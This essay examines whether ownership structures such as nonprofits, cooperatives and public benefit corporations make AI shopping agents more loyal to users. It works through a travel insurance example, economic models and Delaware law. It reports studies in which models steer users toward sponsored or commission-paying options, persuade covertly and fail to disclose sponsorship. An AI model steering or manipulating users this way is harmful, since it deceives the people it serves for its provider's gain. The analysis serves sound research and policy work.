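# Does the ownership structure of an AI agent provider credibly reduce conflicts of interest?

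## How an AI agent's provider can gain at the user's expense, and who can own the provider

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person as well as answering questions. It can search websites, compare offers, fill in forms and make payments. The provider that runs the agent needs income, and part of it may come from sellers or advertisers instead of the user. The provider has a conflict of interest when it gains from the agent doing something worse for the user. Brokers who work on commission had the same problem long before software existed.

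One possible remedy is to change who owns the provider. It could belong to its users, as a credit union belongs to its members. It could have no owners, like a charity, or belong to investors who have accepted a legal duty to some public purpose. Each arrangement raises the questions of whether the agent would serve users more faithfully and whether users could count on that.

An AI agent's provider is the organisation that runs the agent for users and sets its instructions, defaults and sources of income. The model developer is the organisation that trains the underlying AI model. OpenAI is both when a person uses ChatGPT, while a travel company that rents a model and puts its own agent on its website is only a provider. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that AI companies owe users duties like those of a trustee, and that each duty falls on whoever has the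 relevant control. On this view, whoever sets the training goals is accountable for those goals, and whoever monitors and revises the running system is accountable for that monitoring and revision.

### An example: travel insurance

Suppose a 60-year-old woman with asthma plans two weeks in Canada and asks an agent to choose and buy her travel insurance. Existing services come close to this, but the agent in this example would also pay. In May 2026, the travel insurance seller VisitorsCoverage opened an app inside ChatGPT that quotes and compares policies, but customers complete the purchase on the company's own platform (Fox, 2026, *VisitorsCoverage launches first ChatGPT travel insurance app*). The British price-comparison site MoneySuperMarket added travel insurance to its ChatGPT app in August (Cuenca, 2026, *MoneySuperMarket adds travel to its ChatGPT app*). In that case, OpenAI runs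 the assistant and MoneySuperMarket runs the comparison service.

Travel insurance costs around €30 a policy, and sellers can earn a large share of that. EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, surveyed 201 insurers about their 2017 business for *Consumer Protection Issues in Travel Insurance* (2019). On average, they paid 24% of the premium to whoever sold the policy, compared with 18% across non-life insurance. Comparison websites got 35% on average, and one insurer paid as much as 94% to a firm that sold insurance as a sideline. Insurers paid out only 40% of premiums in claims and refused 17% of claims outright. About 70% of them excluded existing medical conditions, and most of those checked the customer's health only when a claim came in. These figures predate AI agents, so they show what sellers could earn, not what any agent earns today.

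The woman could be choosing between two policies, with invented but plausible numbers. Policy A costs €45, covers her asthma and pays the seller 15%, or €6.75. Policy B costs €50, excludes her asthma and pays 50%, or €25. Policy A is better for her on both price and cover, but the provider earns €18.25 more if the agent buys policy B.

### Where the provider's interest comes in

The simplest way for a provider to gain at the user's expense is to take commissions from sellers. Riedl and Desai (2025) call this the "agentic loyalty problem" in *AI Agents and the Law*. In their example, a user wants an item for less than $500, and the agent finds it at $450 and at $425. It buys at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would break the duty of loyalty, the legal rule that an agent must act for the benefit of the person represented. The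 user got the item within budget and may never learn of the lower price.

Advertising pays the provider for attention, and can do so whether or not the woman buys. The insurer behind policy B might pay for a mention in the answer, or for the question that the agent suggests she ask next. Perplexity, an AI search company, tried sponsored follow-up questions and has reportedly phased them out. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) makes the awkward point that such an answer can be accurate and balanced and still lead the user somewhere profitable. Even advice to check the reviews before buying could be neutral help or promotion of one review site. (OpenAI has begun to put advertisements in ChatGPT.)

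A provider that earns money from subscriptions or advertising also gains when people keep coming back. The agent could finish the woman's purchase in a minute, or it could draw her into a long conversation about hotels and recommend an annual policy that she must renew through the same agent. Lange argues that a conflict of loyalty exists wherever engagement or retention metrics influence how a company tunes its assistant, and that a company can breach its duties to users even if no user is harmed.

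Those are reasons to favour policy B. The provider, or the model developer, also has several means of doing it.

Developers adjust a model after its initial training, first with examples of preferred answers and then with ratings of its output. The model can pick up any preference in those examples or ratings, even a well-meant one. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that buys the more expensive of two identical phonographs because its vendor opposes animal cruelty. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested shopping agents in a mock online store and found that different models produced very different market shares for the same goods. Such differences may be unintended, but an insurer's sales could still depend on which model a provider rents, and changing the provider's ownership would not change how the developer trained the model.

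A provider can steer an agent through the system prompt, a block of text placed ahead of the user's request that the user normally does not see. A single line asking the agent to prefer partner insurers where suitable would be enough. Riedl and Desai point out that the February 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules for its models ranked the platform's instructions first, then those of the company building on the platform, and then the user's.

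*Ranking.* Before comparing anything, the agent has to pick which insurers or comparison sites to consult. If it never asks the insurer that sells policy A, the woman will not hear of that policy. The order of the list also matters, though perhaps less than one would expect when a person makes the final choice. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, secretly marked a random fifth of a catalogue as sponsored and had 2,012 e-book readers each pick a book. A sponsored book was chosen by 22.4% of people using a search engine that listed those books near the top, and by 26.8% of people using a chatbot that put them first but described them neutrally, a difference that could easily be chance. When the agent buys on its own, no person looks at the other options, and it buys whatever it ranks first.

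*Personal data.* The agent needs the woman's age, destination and health to find a suitable policy. Insurance Journal's *Insurify Starts App With ChatGPT to Allow Consumers to Shop for Insurance* (2026) describes a car-insurance app that bases its estimates on a driver's location, age, credit and driving history, among other things. Such facts help an agent match a person to a policy, but its provider could also use them to estimate roughly how much that person would pay for a worse one.

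### Having a conflict and acting on it

The agent will not necessarily buy policy B. The provider may have a rule against it or fear for its reputation, and the model itself may not do it. Steering means that the agent moves the user towards an option that pays the provider when another would suit the user better. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) observes that a conversational agent owes its user no fiduciary duty and raises the possibility that it could put an advertiser first without the user's knowledge. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) describes a general assistant that acts in the user's favour by showing alternatives and not inventing availability, which disappoints merchants. The paper advises merchants to run a separate, openly commercial agent.

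*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 models handled the same conflict of interest. Each model worked as a flight-booking agent for a company that earned commission from certain airlines, and the system prompt suggested, without insisting, that the agent prioritise those airlines. When a user asked for a recommendation between a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to people who seemed well off and 49% to people who seemed poor.

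Given the same incentive and wording, the models' conduct ranged from mostly loyal to mostly disloyal. But the experimenters wrote the prompt, so the test measures how readily a model follows a provider that has already decided to steer users, not how many providers make that decision.

In *TourMart*, Liu (2026) tried to measure this effect for travel agents. One model, told that some bookings paid more, wrote sales messages. A second model played the traveller, and a fixed rule turned the traveller's impressions into a yes or a no. Compared with plain factual descriptions of the same offers, the sales messages produced 7.7 more acceptances per hundred cases with one simulated traveller and 3.5 more with another. The smaller effect became statistically significant only in a longer run. Liu had picked borderline cases, where a message could change the answer, and no real travellers took part.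 The figures are better read as evidence that steering can be measured than as an estimate of how much occurs.

### What the user can see afterwards

The woman can see which policy the agent bought, its price and terms, and the conversation, but not the commission, the system prompt, the insurers the agent never consulted or how the agent was trained. The answer will not read badly either. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing a model to work advertisements into its replies lowered its scores on some standard benchmarks by only about 2%.

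People are poor at noticing when a chatbot steers them. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to persuade, 61.2% of participants chose a sponsored book, and fewer than a quarter reported any bias. Adding a "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand lowered the share choosing a sponsored book to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant drop. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, it persuaded fewer people (40.7%), but hardly anyone could identify the promoted books. These were free e-books, and people may look harder at an insurance policy. Labels also depend on the agent showing them. In the flight test of Wu and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Opus steered less than most models but failed to disclose the sponsorship in 98% of the cases where disclosure was at issue.

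Users have some defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that asking for a comparison table, in about thirty tokens (a couple of dozen words), removed the sponsored-recommendation effect in all twelve models tested, except for harmful products. The woman could do the same if she thought of it and the agent reported back before paying. The table would still leave out any insurer the agent had not consulted.

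Most people who buy insurance never make a claim, so they never find out whether the insurer would pay, which is a policy's main quality. If the woman does have an asthma attack in Toronto and the insurer refuses the bill, she learns that the policy was wrong for her, but not whether the agent made an honest mistake or steered her. Economists have long studied services whose quality customers cannot judge even afterwards, a problem called "uncheckable quality" here. The provider's own staff may know little more than the customer about whether a recommendation was good. As Liu points out, the usual measure of success is whether customers buy, and a message that sells an unsuitable product raises sales just as a good recommendation does.

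### Who can own a provider

*Ownership and Organizational Form* (Hansmann, 2006) defines a firm's owners as the people who have the right to control it and the right to its net earnings. Control here means the formal right to elect the board and to vote on major changes such as a merger. By this definition, shareholders of a large listed company are owners even though they may use that right so weakly that the managers in effect appoint themselves. *Who Owns a Firm*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter, similarly notes that the many owners of cooperatives and mutuals find managers hard to monitor.

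A firm's owners are nearly always people who already deal with it. In an ordinary company they supply the capital, and Hansmann calls it a kind of cooperative of investors. In a mutual or a cooperative they are often the customers. A nonprofit has no owners, because the law separates control from the right to the surplus. A board controls the organisation, but the non-distribution constraint forbids it to pay the surplus to those in control. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is an investor-owned company whose directors must by law balance profit with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects.

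The provider's ownership structure determines who gets the €25 commission on policy B, after costs. In an investor-owned company or a PBC, it belongs to the shareholders. A nonprofit keeps it to spend on its purpose (or on salaries). A user-owned provider returns it to its users, including the woman, but whether that would change the agent's conduct is disputed.

| Form | Who gets the surplus | Who picks the board | Who can sue over the way the board runs it |
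|---|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned company | Shareholders | Shareholders | Shareholders, on the company's behalf |
| PBC | Shareholders | Shareholders | Over the duty to balance profit and purpose, only shareholders with a large enough stake |
| Nonprofit | Nobody; it stays in the organisation | Usually the sitting board, or voting members if there are any | The state attorney general, directors, and members if there are any |
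| Mutual or cooperative | Customers or members | Customers or members | Members, on the organisation's behalf |

The last column covers only suits over the board's conduct, and a customer of any of the four can still sue over a broken contract. The entries follow American law, and details vary by state. In Delaware, the plaintiffs suing over a PBC must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less, according to Justia's *2023 Delaware Code* (2023), an online copy of the state's statutes. New York's nonprofit law, in Justia's *2019 New York Laws* (2019), allows suits by the attorney general, the nonprofit itself, its directors, officers and members, and a few others such as a bankruptcy trustee. It doesn't include people who merely use the nonprofit's services.

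A nonprofit with members is not necessarily controlled by its users. In Turner v. Victoria, a California case, the directors of a charitable foundation were also its only members. *Can a Member Bring a Derivative Action*, a note by the law firm Allen Matkins, explains that California law also lets a nonprofit call people members without giving them a member's legal rights. An AI provider could therefore call its subscribers members without giving them a vote or standing in court.

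### What makes a promise of loyalty credible

Any provider can promise the woman that commissions will never affect its agent, but an employee could easily break that promise by adding a line to the system prompt, and she would see no difference. Liu notes that travel companies already write internal rules of this sort, such as an instruction not to mention higher-commission options first, and that outsiders cannot audit them. The rules can also stop working without warning when the model changes.

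A commitment is credible when others can rely on it because breaking it is barred or would hurt whoever made it. A company might treat its users honestly for ten years out of conviction and still be free to stop when it has new managers or needs money. Ownership could in principle provide a firmer constraint, because it settles who can replace the board and who can take the surplus, and managers usually cannot rewrite those rights on their own. How well this protects the woman depends on how hard the rights are to change, who may defend them, and whether anyone can detect a breach. She cannot detect one from her side of the conversation, so that falls to people with access to the provider's contracts and instructions, such as its directors, an auditor, or an attorney general with the power to demand documents.

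## The view that a provider without outside shareholders would be more faithful

The woman buying travel insurance cannot see whether the agent steered her towards policy B, but she can find out who would have kept the €25 commission. People who favour nonprofit or customer ownership therefore focus on who keeps the money. They argue that if it stays in the organisation or goes back to its users, those in charge have less reason to pursue it, and she has less need to watch them.

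### Contract failure

Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, made the case for nonprofits in a 1980 article, *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*. Buyers can usually tell whether they got what the seller promised, and if they didn't, they can complain, sue or shop elsewhere. When they can't tell, the seller can save money by delivering less than promised, and buyers who expect this pay less or stay away. Hansmann called this problem contract failure. A nonprofit can cheat too, but the people who control it can't keep the money this saves, so buyers who can't check quality do better with a nonprofit.

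Charities are the clearest case. A donor who pays Oxfam to feed people in a famine cannot find out what her own contribution bought. If Oxfam had shareholders, they would profit by sending less food. Hansmann adds that donors are too scattered and change too often to own and supervise the charity themselves, so the best option is an organisation without owners. He applies the same reasoning to some services whose quality is hidden, such as nursing homes, which can save on staff by sedating residents.

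Managers who cannot take profits still need some reason to work well. Hansmann argues that pride, professional standards and identification with the organisation's goals guide them instead. Hwang and Lund (2025), two law professors writing on the University of Oxford's law faculty blog, argue from the long economic success of nonprofit businesses that accountability to shareholders is not the only way to keep managers disciplined.

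The argument is weaker for AI agents, though, because their users are customers, not donors. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* argues that contract failure helps explain charities that depend on gifts but confuses the analysis of nonprofits that exist to serve their customers. Hansmann (1981) himself, replying to a critic, stressed that contract failure is much weaker in the services that nonprofits typically sell than in those that donors pay for. His examples of nonprofits that sell their services included summer camps, where parents can learn about the service from their children.

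An agent that buys insurance seems to fall between the camp and the charity, because the woman sees the policy but little of how the agent chose it.

### A model with a selfish founder

Hansmann's argument doesn't explain why anyone would start a nonprofit and give up the profits. In Glaeser and Shleifer's mathematical model (*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, 2001), even an entirely selfish founder may choose the nonprofit form because customers will pay more for the product.

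The order of events matters. The founder first chooses between nonprofit and for-profit status. Then the founder sells one unit of the product at a price P and collects the money. Only after that does the founder decide on the quality, q, and deliver. No court can verify q, so a contract cannot fix it. Customers know all this, and they pay according to the quality they expect:

P = z − m(q* − q̂)

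Here q* is full quality, q̂ is the quality customers expect, z is what they would pay for full quality, and m is how much the price falls per unit of expected shortfall.

Providing quality q costs the founder c(q) in cash, and each further improvement costs more than the last. If quality falls short of the full level, q*, the founder also suffers a non-cash loss of b(q* − q), such as a worse reputation or a bad conscience. A for-profit founder keeps the cash profit, P − c(q), while a nonprofit founder has to spend it inside the organisation, for example on better offices or longer holidays. Each dollar spent this way is worth only a fraction d of a dollar in the founder's pocket.

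By the time the founder chooses q, the customer has already paid, so P no longer depends on the choice. The for-profit founder picks the q that maximises

P − c(q) − b(q* − q)

and the nonprofit founder picks the q that maximises

d[P − c(q)] − b(q* − q).

For the for-profit founder, one more unit of quality costs c′(q) and saves b, so this founder stops improving the product where c′(q) = b. The nonprofit founder feels only a fraction d of the cost and stops where d·c′(q) = b, or c′(q) = b/d. Because d is less than one, b/d is larger than b, and the nonprofit founder chooses higher quality.

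Now let the product be an agent, and let q be the share of its recommendations that ignore commissions, with q* = 1. The cost c(q) is the commission income that the provider gives up. Take c(q) = q²/2, so that c′(q) = q. The provider then gives up its smallest commissions first, and each further one is larger. With b = 0.4 and d = 0.5, the for-profit provider's agent ignores commissions in 40% of its recommendations (q = 0.4) and the nonprofit's agent in 80% (q = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8). The two founders care equally little about users, and the agents differ only because a dollar of commission is worth less to the nonprofit's founder.

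The founder foresees all of this when choosing the form, and weighs the higher price a nonprofit can charge against the loss from taking the surplus as perks. Suppose one unit of money is $100 a year, and a user would pay that much for an agent that always ignored commissions (z = 1). If she cares a lot about loyalty, m might be 0.9, and an agent that never ignored commissions would be worth only $10 to her. If she cares less, m might be 0.5, and that agent would be worth $50.

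| Per user, per year | For-profit, m = 0.9 | Nonprofit, m = 0.9 | For-profit, m = 0.5 | Nonprofit, m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that ignore commissions | 40% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Price the user pays | $46 | $82 | $70 | $90 |
| Commission income given up | $8 | $32 | $8 | $32 |
| Surplus | $38 | $50 | $62 | $58 |
| Worth of that surplus to the founder | $38 | $25 | $62 | $29 |
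| Founder's non-cash cost of falling short | $24 | $8 | $24 | $8 |
| What the founder ends up with | $14 | $17 | $38 | $21 |

The founder does better with a nonprofit when m is 0.9 and with a for-profit company when m is 0.5. With these numbers, the two forms tie at m = 0.84, and the founder does better with a nonprofit above that. (The proposition printed in Glaeser and Shleifer's paper reverses the two sides, but their proof and discussion agree with the table.) So nonprofits should appear where customers care strongly about quality that they cannot enforce.

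In this model, the user gets a more faithful agent, but the price rises from $46 to $82 because the extra loyalty is worth $36 to her. The gain goes to the founder. An actual nonprofit might charge less. Glaeser and Shleifer mention founders who keep prices low out of altruism or to attract donations, and who then have to ration places, as Harvard does.

The model also gives a reason to doubt that the most successful AI companies would choose this form. Raising z, the value of a fully loyal agent, raises both the founder's profit and the tie point. At z = 2 the tie point is m = 1.84, so a user with m = 0.9 would now face a for-profit provider. The larger the profit, the more a founder loses by taking it as perks such as office furniture instead of cash, and Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. They expect nonprofits where profits are modest,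 donations matter, founders have public-spirited motives and customers cannot easily switch.

### What d and b stand for in practice

The nonprofit's advantage depends on d staying well below one. With b still at 0.4, a d of 0.8 lowers the nonprofit's loyal share from 80% to 50%, and a d of 0.95 lowers it to 42%. At d = 1, a dollar inside the organisation is worth as much as a dollar in the pocket, and the nonprofit behaves exactly like the for-profit company. A provider could get close to d = 1 without breaking the non-distribution constraint, for example by paying executives large bonuses that rise with commission income. With d close to zero, no selfish founder would choose the nonprofit form.

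A board can hold d down if its members don't benefit from perks or don't care about them. Glaeser and Shleifer think donors are close to ideal board members, since they want their money to go to the cause. But Glaeser (2002), in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, notes that nonprofit boards rarely answer to anyone outside the organisation, and expects many nonprofits to come to resemble workers' cooperatives. In such an organisation d would be high, because staff would run it partly for their own benefit and spend the surplus on things they value.

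The nonprofit form multiplies the other quantity, b, by 1/d, so if the founder suffers nothing from disloyalty, b is zero and both kinds of agent follow commissions every time. Part of b is the loss of reputation, which is small if nobody notices the steering. Evidence suggests that people rarely notice a chatbot steering them, so for an AI agent most of b may have to come from the founder's conscience, and the nonprofit form would magnify whatever conscience the founder has.

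Founders who care more about quality may be more likely to choose the nonprofit form. Glaeser and Shleifer derive this under a technical assumption and suggest that customers could treat nonprofit status as a sign of such a founder. That sign would help customers, but it would reflect a selection effect, so a law that forced every provider to become a nonprofit would not make founders care more about quality.

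*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), in the *American Business Law Journal*, goes further and concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. It rejects the usual method of comparing what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain by cheating. Glaeser and Shleifer's model partly escapes this criticism because its founder weighs the gain against a cost, but it assumes that the cost is the same in both forms. If nonprofit managers felt the cost half as strongly, perhaps because the public gives them the benefit of the doubt, b would be 0.2 for them, b/d would be 0.4, and the nonprofit's agent would be exactly as disloyal as the for-profit's. Theory cannot settle whether nonprofit managers do feel the cost that much less.

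Glaeser and Shleifer list reputation, competition and certification as alternatives to the nonprofit form. In their diamond example, jewellers operate for profit, but buyers can rely on grades from the Gemological Institute of America, a nonprofit, presumably so that sellers have less power to corrupt it. An AI agent's provider could likewise have shareholders and submit to a nonprofit auditor, if the auditor could see the commissions and the instructions.

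### Customers as owners

Customer ownership leaves the profit motive in place and changes who receives the profit. Hansmann developed the theory in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996). A firm that its customers do not own may be able to exploit them because it has a monopoly, because they cannot easily leave, or because they cannot judge what they are buying. If the customers own the firm, whatever it takes from them comes back to them, so it has little reason to exploit them. Abrardi, Colombo and Mori write that owners who are also consumers take into account the benefit consumers get from the product, while investors do not.

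Hansmann recounts that early in the 20th century, American farmers could not tell what was in the fertiliser and hybrid seed on sale, and investor-owned producers took advantage. The farmers responded by setting up cooperatives to make and sell both products. Investor-owned firms regained the market only once buyers could judge quality, partly because of federal disclosure rules. The farmers' problem resembles that of the woman buying insurance through an agent.

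Ownership has costs of its own, and Hansmann's theory sets them against the costs of contracting. Write O(j) for the cost of ownership when group j owns the firm, which includes supervising managers, bearing risk and reaching joint decisions. Write K(i, j) for the losses and precautions that group i then faces in dealing with the firm. The group might be customers, workers, suppliers or investors. The efficient owner is the group j for which

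O(j) + Σᵢ K(i, j)

is smallest, adding up K over all the groups. Users of an AI agent may be the group most exposed to exploitation and still not be the best owners, if they would be bad at owning. For Orts, in *The Ownership of Enterprise*, a review that shares its title with the book, the main lesson is that no single form is best everywhere, and that investor ownership itself depends on circumstances.

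Hansmann thinks joint decision-making accounts for a large part of these costs, and that owners keep it low only when they want much the same things. He points to how far firms go to keep their owners alike. Farm marketing cooperatives typically handle a single crop, although handling several would spread the risk. Leading law firms once divided profits among partners strictly by age, which gave nobody a reason to work harder but avoided arguments. Joint ownership comes under strain when owners' interests diverge. *Firms, Nonprofits, and Cooperatives* (Herbst et al., 2016) describes stock exchanges that belonged to their members until new trading systems set large international banks against local specialists.

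In the travel insurance example, if a user-owned provider had no running costs and refunded every commission to the buyer, policy A would cost €38.25 (€45 less €6.75) and policy B, which excludes asthma, would cost €25 (€50 less €25). For a healthy member who gets the same cover from both policies, B would then be the better buy, and an agent would be right to recommend it. The woman would also save €13.25 by choosing B, but she would lose the cover she needs.

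A good agent would recommend different policies to the two members. But members also vote for the board, and the board sets defaults, such as which insurers the agent consults first, so the conflict between the provider and its users becomes a conflict between users. A healthy majority would benefit from a list full of high-commission insurers. The conflict is worse if the provider pools its commissions and pays everyone an equal dividend, because each member then gains a little whenever the agent sells policy B to someone else.

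Even so, a vote may serve most users better than the market does. *The ownership of firms* (2018), a summary of Hansmann's book, explains that a company selling in a market adjusts its product to suit the marginal customer, who is about to leave, so customers who would stay anyway have little influence. Majority voting tends to favour the median member, who is usually closer to the average than the marginal customer is. An agent's long-standing users have given it their records and preferences and would find it tiresome to start again elsewhere, so a company can neglect them with little risk of losing them.

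Hansmann's theory also suggests when to prefer a nonprofit to a cooperative. Farmers make good owners of a supply cooperative because they know the business and deal with it constantly. Someone who uses an agent twice a year to book a holiday lacks that knowledge and regular contact, and is more like a donor to Oxfam. The theory therefore suggests a nonprofit for a provider with millions of occasional users, and a cooperative for one that serves, say, a few thousand pharmacists. Critics doubt that members control their managers in either case.

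### Proposals for AI companies

OpenAI's founders made a version of the nonprofit argument in 2015. *Who should control AI?* (Griffin, 2025) recounts that they set up a research lab with donors and no shareholders so that it could work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They were worried about advanced AI harming humanity rather than about an assistant recommending the wrong insurance, but they too saw the need to pay investors as a source of bad decisions.

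Griffin proposes that employees should elect the boards of AI companies. Her model is Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that gives current employees shares with ten votes each, while outside investors get one vote per share. Under this structure, employees have a majority of the votes once they hold more than one eleventh of the shares, or about 9.1%. At the delivery company UPS, which has the same voting structure, employees own about 15% of the shares and cast 64% of the votes. Griffin's main evidence is that it has often been employees who exposed misconduct, including at Enron and Theranos.

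Employees could see the system prompt and the commission contracts, which users cannot, so they are well placed to detect steering. It is less clear that they would want to stop it, since employees who own shares profit from commissions like any other shareholder. Hansmann raises a similar doubt about professional firms owned by their staff. He sees no reason why such firms would not value a colleague's talent for exploiting clients who cannot judge quality.

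Nathan Schneider, Divya Siddarth and Joal Stein come closer to user ownership in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, an essay addressed to the companies that develop the most advanced models. They count co-ownership of models among the meanings of "democratizing" AI, but they make the more modest recommendation that companies find ways to give workers and users a significant voice. One way would be a council of experts and members of the public, which might hold a board seat or only advise. Separate juries would judge whether a model's social effects had become unacceptable.

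With a one-seat council, shareholders would still receive the full commission on policy B, so d in Glaeser and Shleifer's model would still be one. The golden share, another of the essay's proposals, would also leave d at one. It lets an outside body block specified violations of the company's mission, so it could stop the company from abandoning a written rule against steering, but it would not reduce the reward for breaking the rule quietly.

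The essay's proposal for a perpetual purpose trust would change more. A trust with a stated purpose and no human owner becomes the company's parent, as happened at the clothing company Patagonia. If the trust had to spend the profits on its purpose, the provider's incentives would be close to a nonprofit's. But under the proposal, a trust could also promise employees a share of the profits, which would push d back up.

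The essay discusses cooperatives mainly as owners of shared infrastructure. Its example is Visa, which Bank of America handed over to the banks that issued its cards because they did not want to depend on a system owned by a competitor. The cooperative's members were banks, not cardholders. An AI system owned the same way would belong to the companies that build agents on it, perhaps including the site that sells the woman her insurance, and she would still be their customer.

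## The view that investors can stay if the company's charter binds it

Nonprofits and cooperatives cannot sell ordinary shares to outsiders, and AI companies have needed more money than donors or members usually supply. Some people would therefore keep investors but limit their control. They would make the provider a public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors may lawfully give up profit to avoid causing harm, and let a trust or foundation choose most of the directors. Investors would still receive the profits, but they could not replace the board for giving some up.

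Anthropic and OpenAI both have versions of this structure. If either company let its agent sell travel insurance, its shareholders would still receive the commission on policy B, so the financial incentive to steer the woman toward it would be as large as at any investor-owned company. The structure changes who decides whether to pursue that commission and what they may legally weigh against it.

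### Why directors might need permission to refuse money

Directors of an ordinary company already have a lot of freedom. They could turn down insurance commissions by arguing that an honest agent will win more customers, and an American court would be very unlikely to overrule them. They get into legal trouble when they admit that refusing the commissions will lose shareholders money that the company will never earn back.

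Craig Newmark, who founded the classified advertising site Craigslist, and Jim Buckmaster, its chief executive, earned far less from the site than they could have because they preferred to run it as a community service. They also adopted a plan to stop eBay, a minority shareholder, from buying more of the company. eBay sued, and in 2010 a Delaware court cancelled the plan. The judge accepted that the two men were sincere but held that directors of a for-profit company cannot defend a policy whose admitted aim is to earn its shareholders less.

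Takeover bids raise the same problem. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press story, quotes the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company's advisers thought it was worth that, in Gadinis's view, even directors who distrusted him would have breached their duties by refusing. The board of a PBC could have weighed the effect on the public and said no. An AI agent's provider might face a similar bid, because a retailer or an advertising company could pay more for millions of trusting users than a buyer who planned to keep the agent's recommendations unchanged.

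### What Delaware law requires of a PBC

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies. Under Delaware law, the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit named in its charter. The woman buying insurance is one of the people materially affected. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public, gives the company's public benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

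The statute contains no formula for the balance. Suppose that steering would move 100,000 customers a year from policy A to policy B and earn the provider an extra €1.8 million. Directors of a PBC may refuse the money, or they may accept it to fund something they think worthwhile, after considering what the customers would lose. A court will uphold either decision if the directors informed themselves, had no personal conflict, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Sellers of travel insurance routinely take commissions, so a decision to take them would easily meet that last condition. Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict. A company's charter can also protect directors from paying damages for getting the balance wrong.

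Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balance, and going public made that stake much easier to reach at Anthropic. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives a closing share price of $88.91 on November 20, at which the $2 million minimum for a listed company comes to about 22,500 shares. Shareholders of an unlisted company need 2%, which would cost around $30 billion at the same price. But the shareholders who can sue would also receive the commission, so few of them are likely to object to it. The woman cannot sue on this ground, since the statute expressly provides that directors owe no duty to people merely because the company's conduct affects them or because they have an interest in its public benefit.

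A PBC must send its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has served its public benefit and the people it affects. The statement has to set out the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts about that progress, and an assessment of it. The board chooses the objectives and standards, and no outsider has to check the statement unless the charter requires it. A provider could describe its donations and safety research and leave out its insurance commissions.

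Giving up PBC status has also become easier. Until 2020, it required the approval of two-thirds of the voting shares. Now the board can propose an ordinary charter amendment, and a simple majority is enough unless the charter sets a higher bar. On its own, PBC status allows directors to refuse the commission but puts very little pressure on them to do so.

### How PBCs have behaved

Researchers have found little evidence that the legal duties alone have much force. *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), by J. Haskell Murray, found that fewer than one in ten of a sample of benefit corporations, the equivalent form in other American states, had published the reports that state law required. *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (2021), by Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon, examined the purposes that the most economically important PBCs had written into their charters and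 concluded that most were too vague to be legally significant. Neither study compared how PBCs and ordinary companies treat their customers, which is what the woman would want to know.

The flight-booking test by Wu and colleagues allows a very crude comparison between PBCs and other companies. Among one model each from four companies, Anthropic's steered least, followed by Google's, OpenAI's and xAI's. Only Anthropic and OpenAI were PBCs. Four models are too few to show whether legal form matters, and OpenAI had been a PBC for only a few weeks when it released the model tested.

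There is also little experience with large PBCs. Ortutay lists the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva among the few listed PBCs, and all are far smaller than Anthropic. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor Ortutay interviewed, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. Defenders of the model mostly concede that the statute is weak and rely on the second part of the structure, a body outside the shareholders' control that picks the directors.

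### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Its new charter creates five classes of stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes these classes and the October filing.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
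| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | Yes, the same as Class A | None, except where the law requires them |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes most of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Only on certain limited matters |

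Investors accepted these terms. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, and it still raised more than $100 billion. According to Zinner, Amazon holds 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, with no general vote. This is good evidence that a company can attract capital without giving investors control. It is weaker evidence that the charter binds the company, because investors may have paid so much in the expectation that the company will refuse very little.

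Some of these investors have other ways to exert influence. Zinner points out that several suppliers of chips and computing capacity own Class N shares and also have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses rent payments, though the contracts don't show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. Amazon runs a large online store, and Google sells advertising. If Anthropic's agent favoured products on Amazon, Amazon would gain both as a seller and as a shareholder. The structure helps users here because Amazon's shares give it no vote it could use to demand this.

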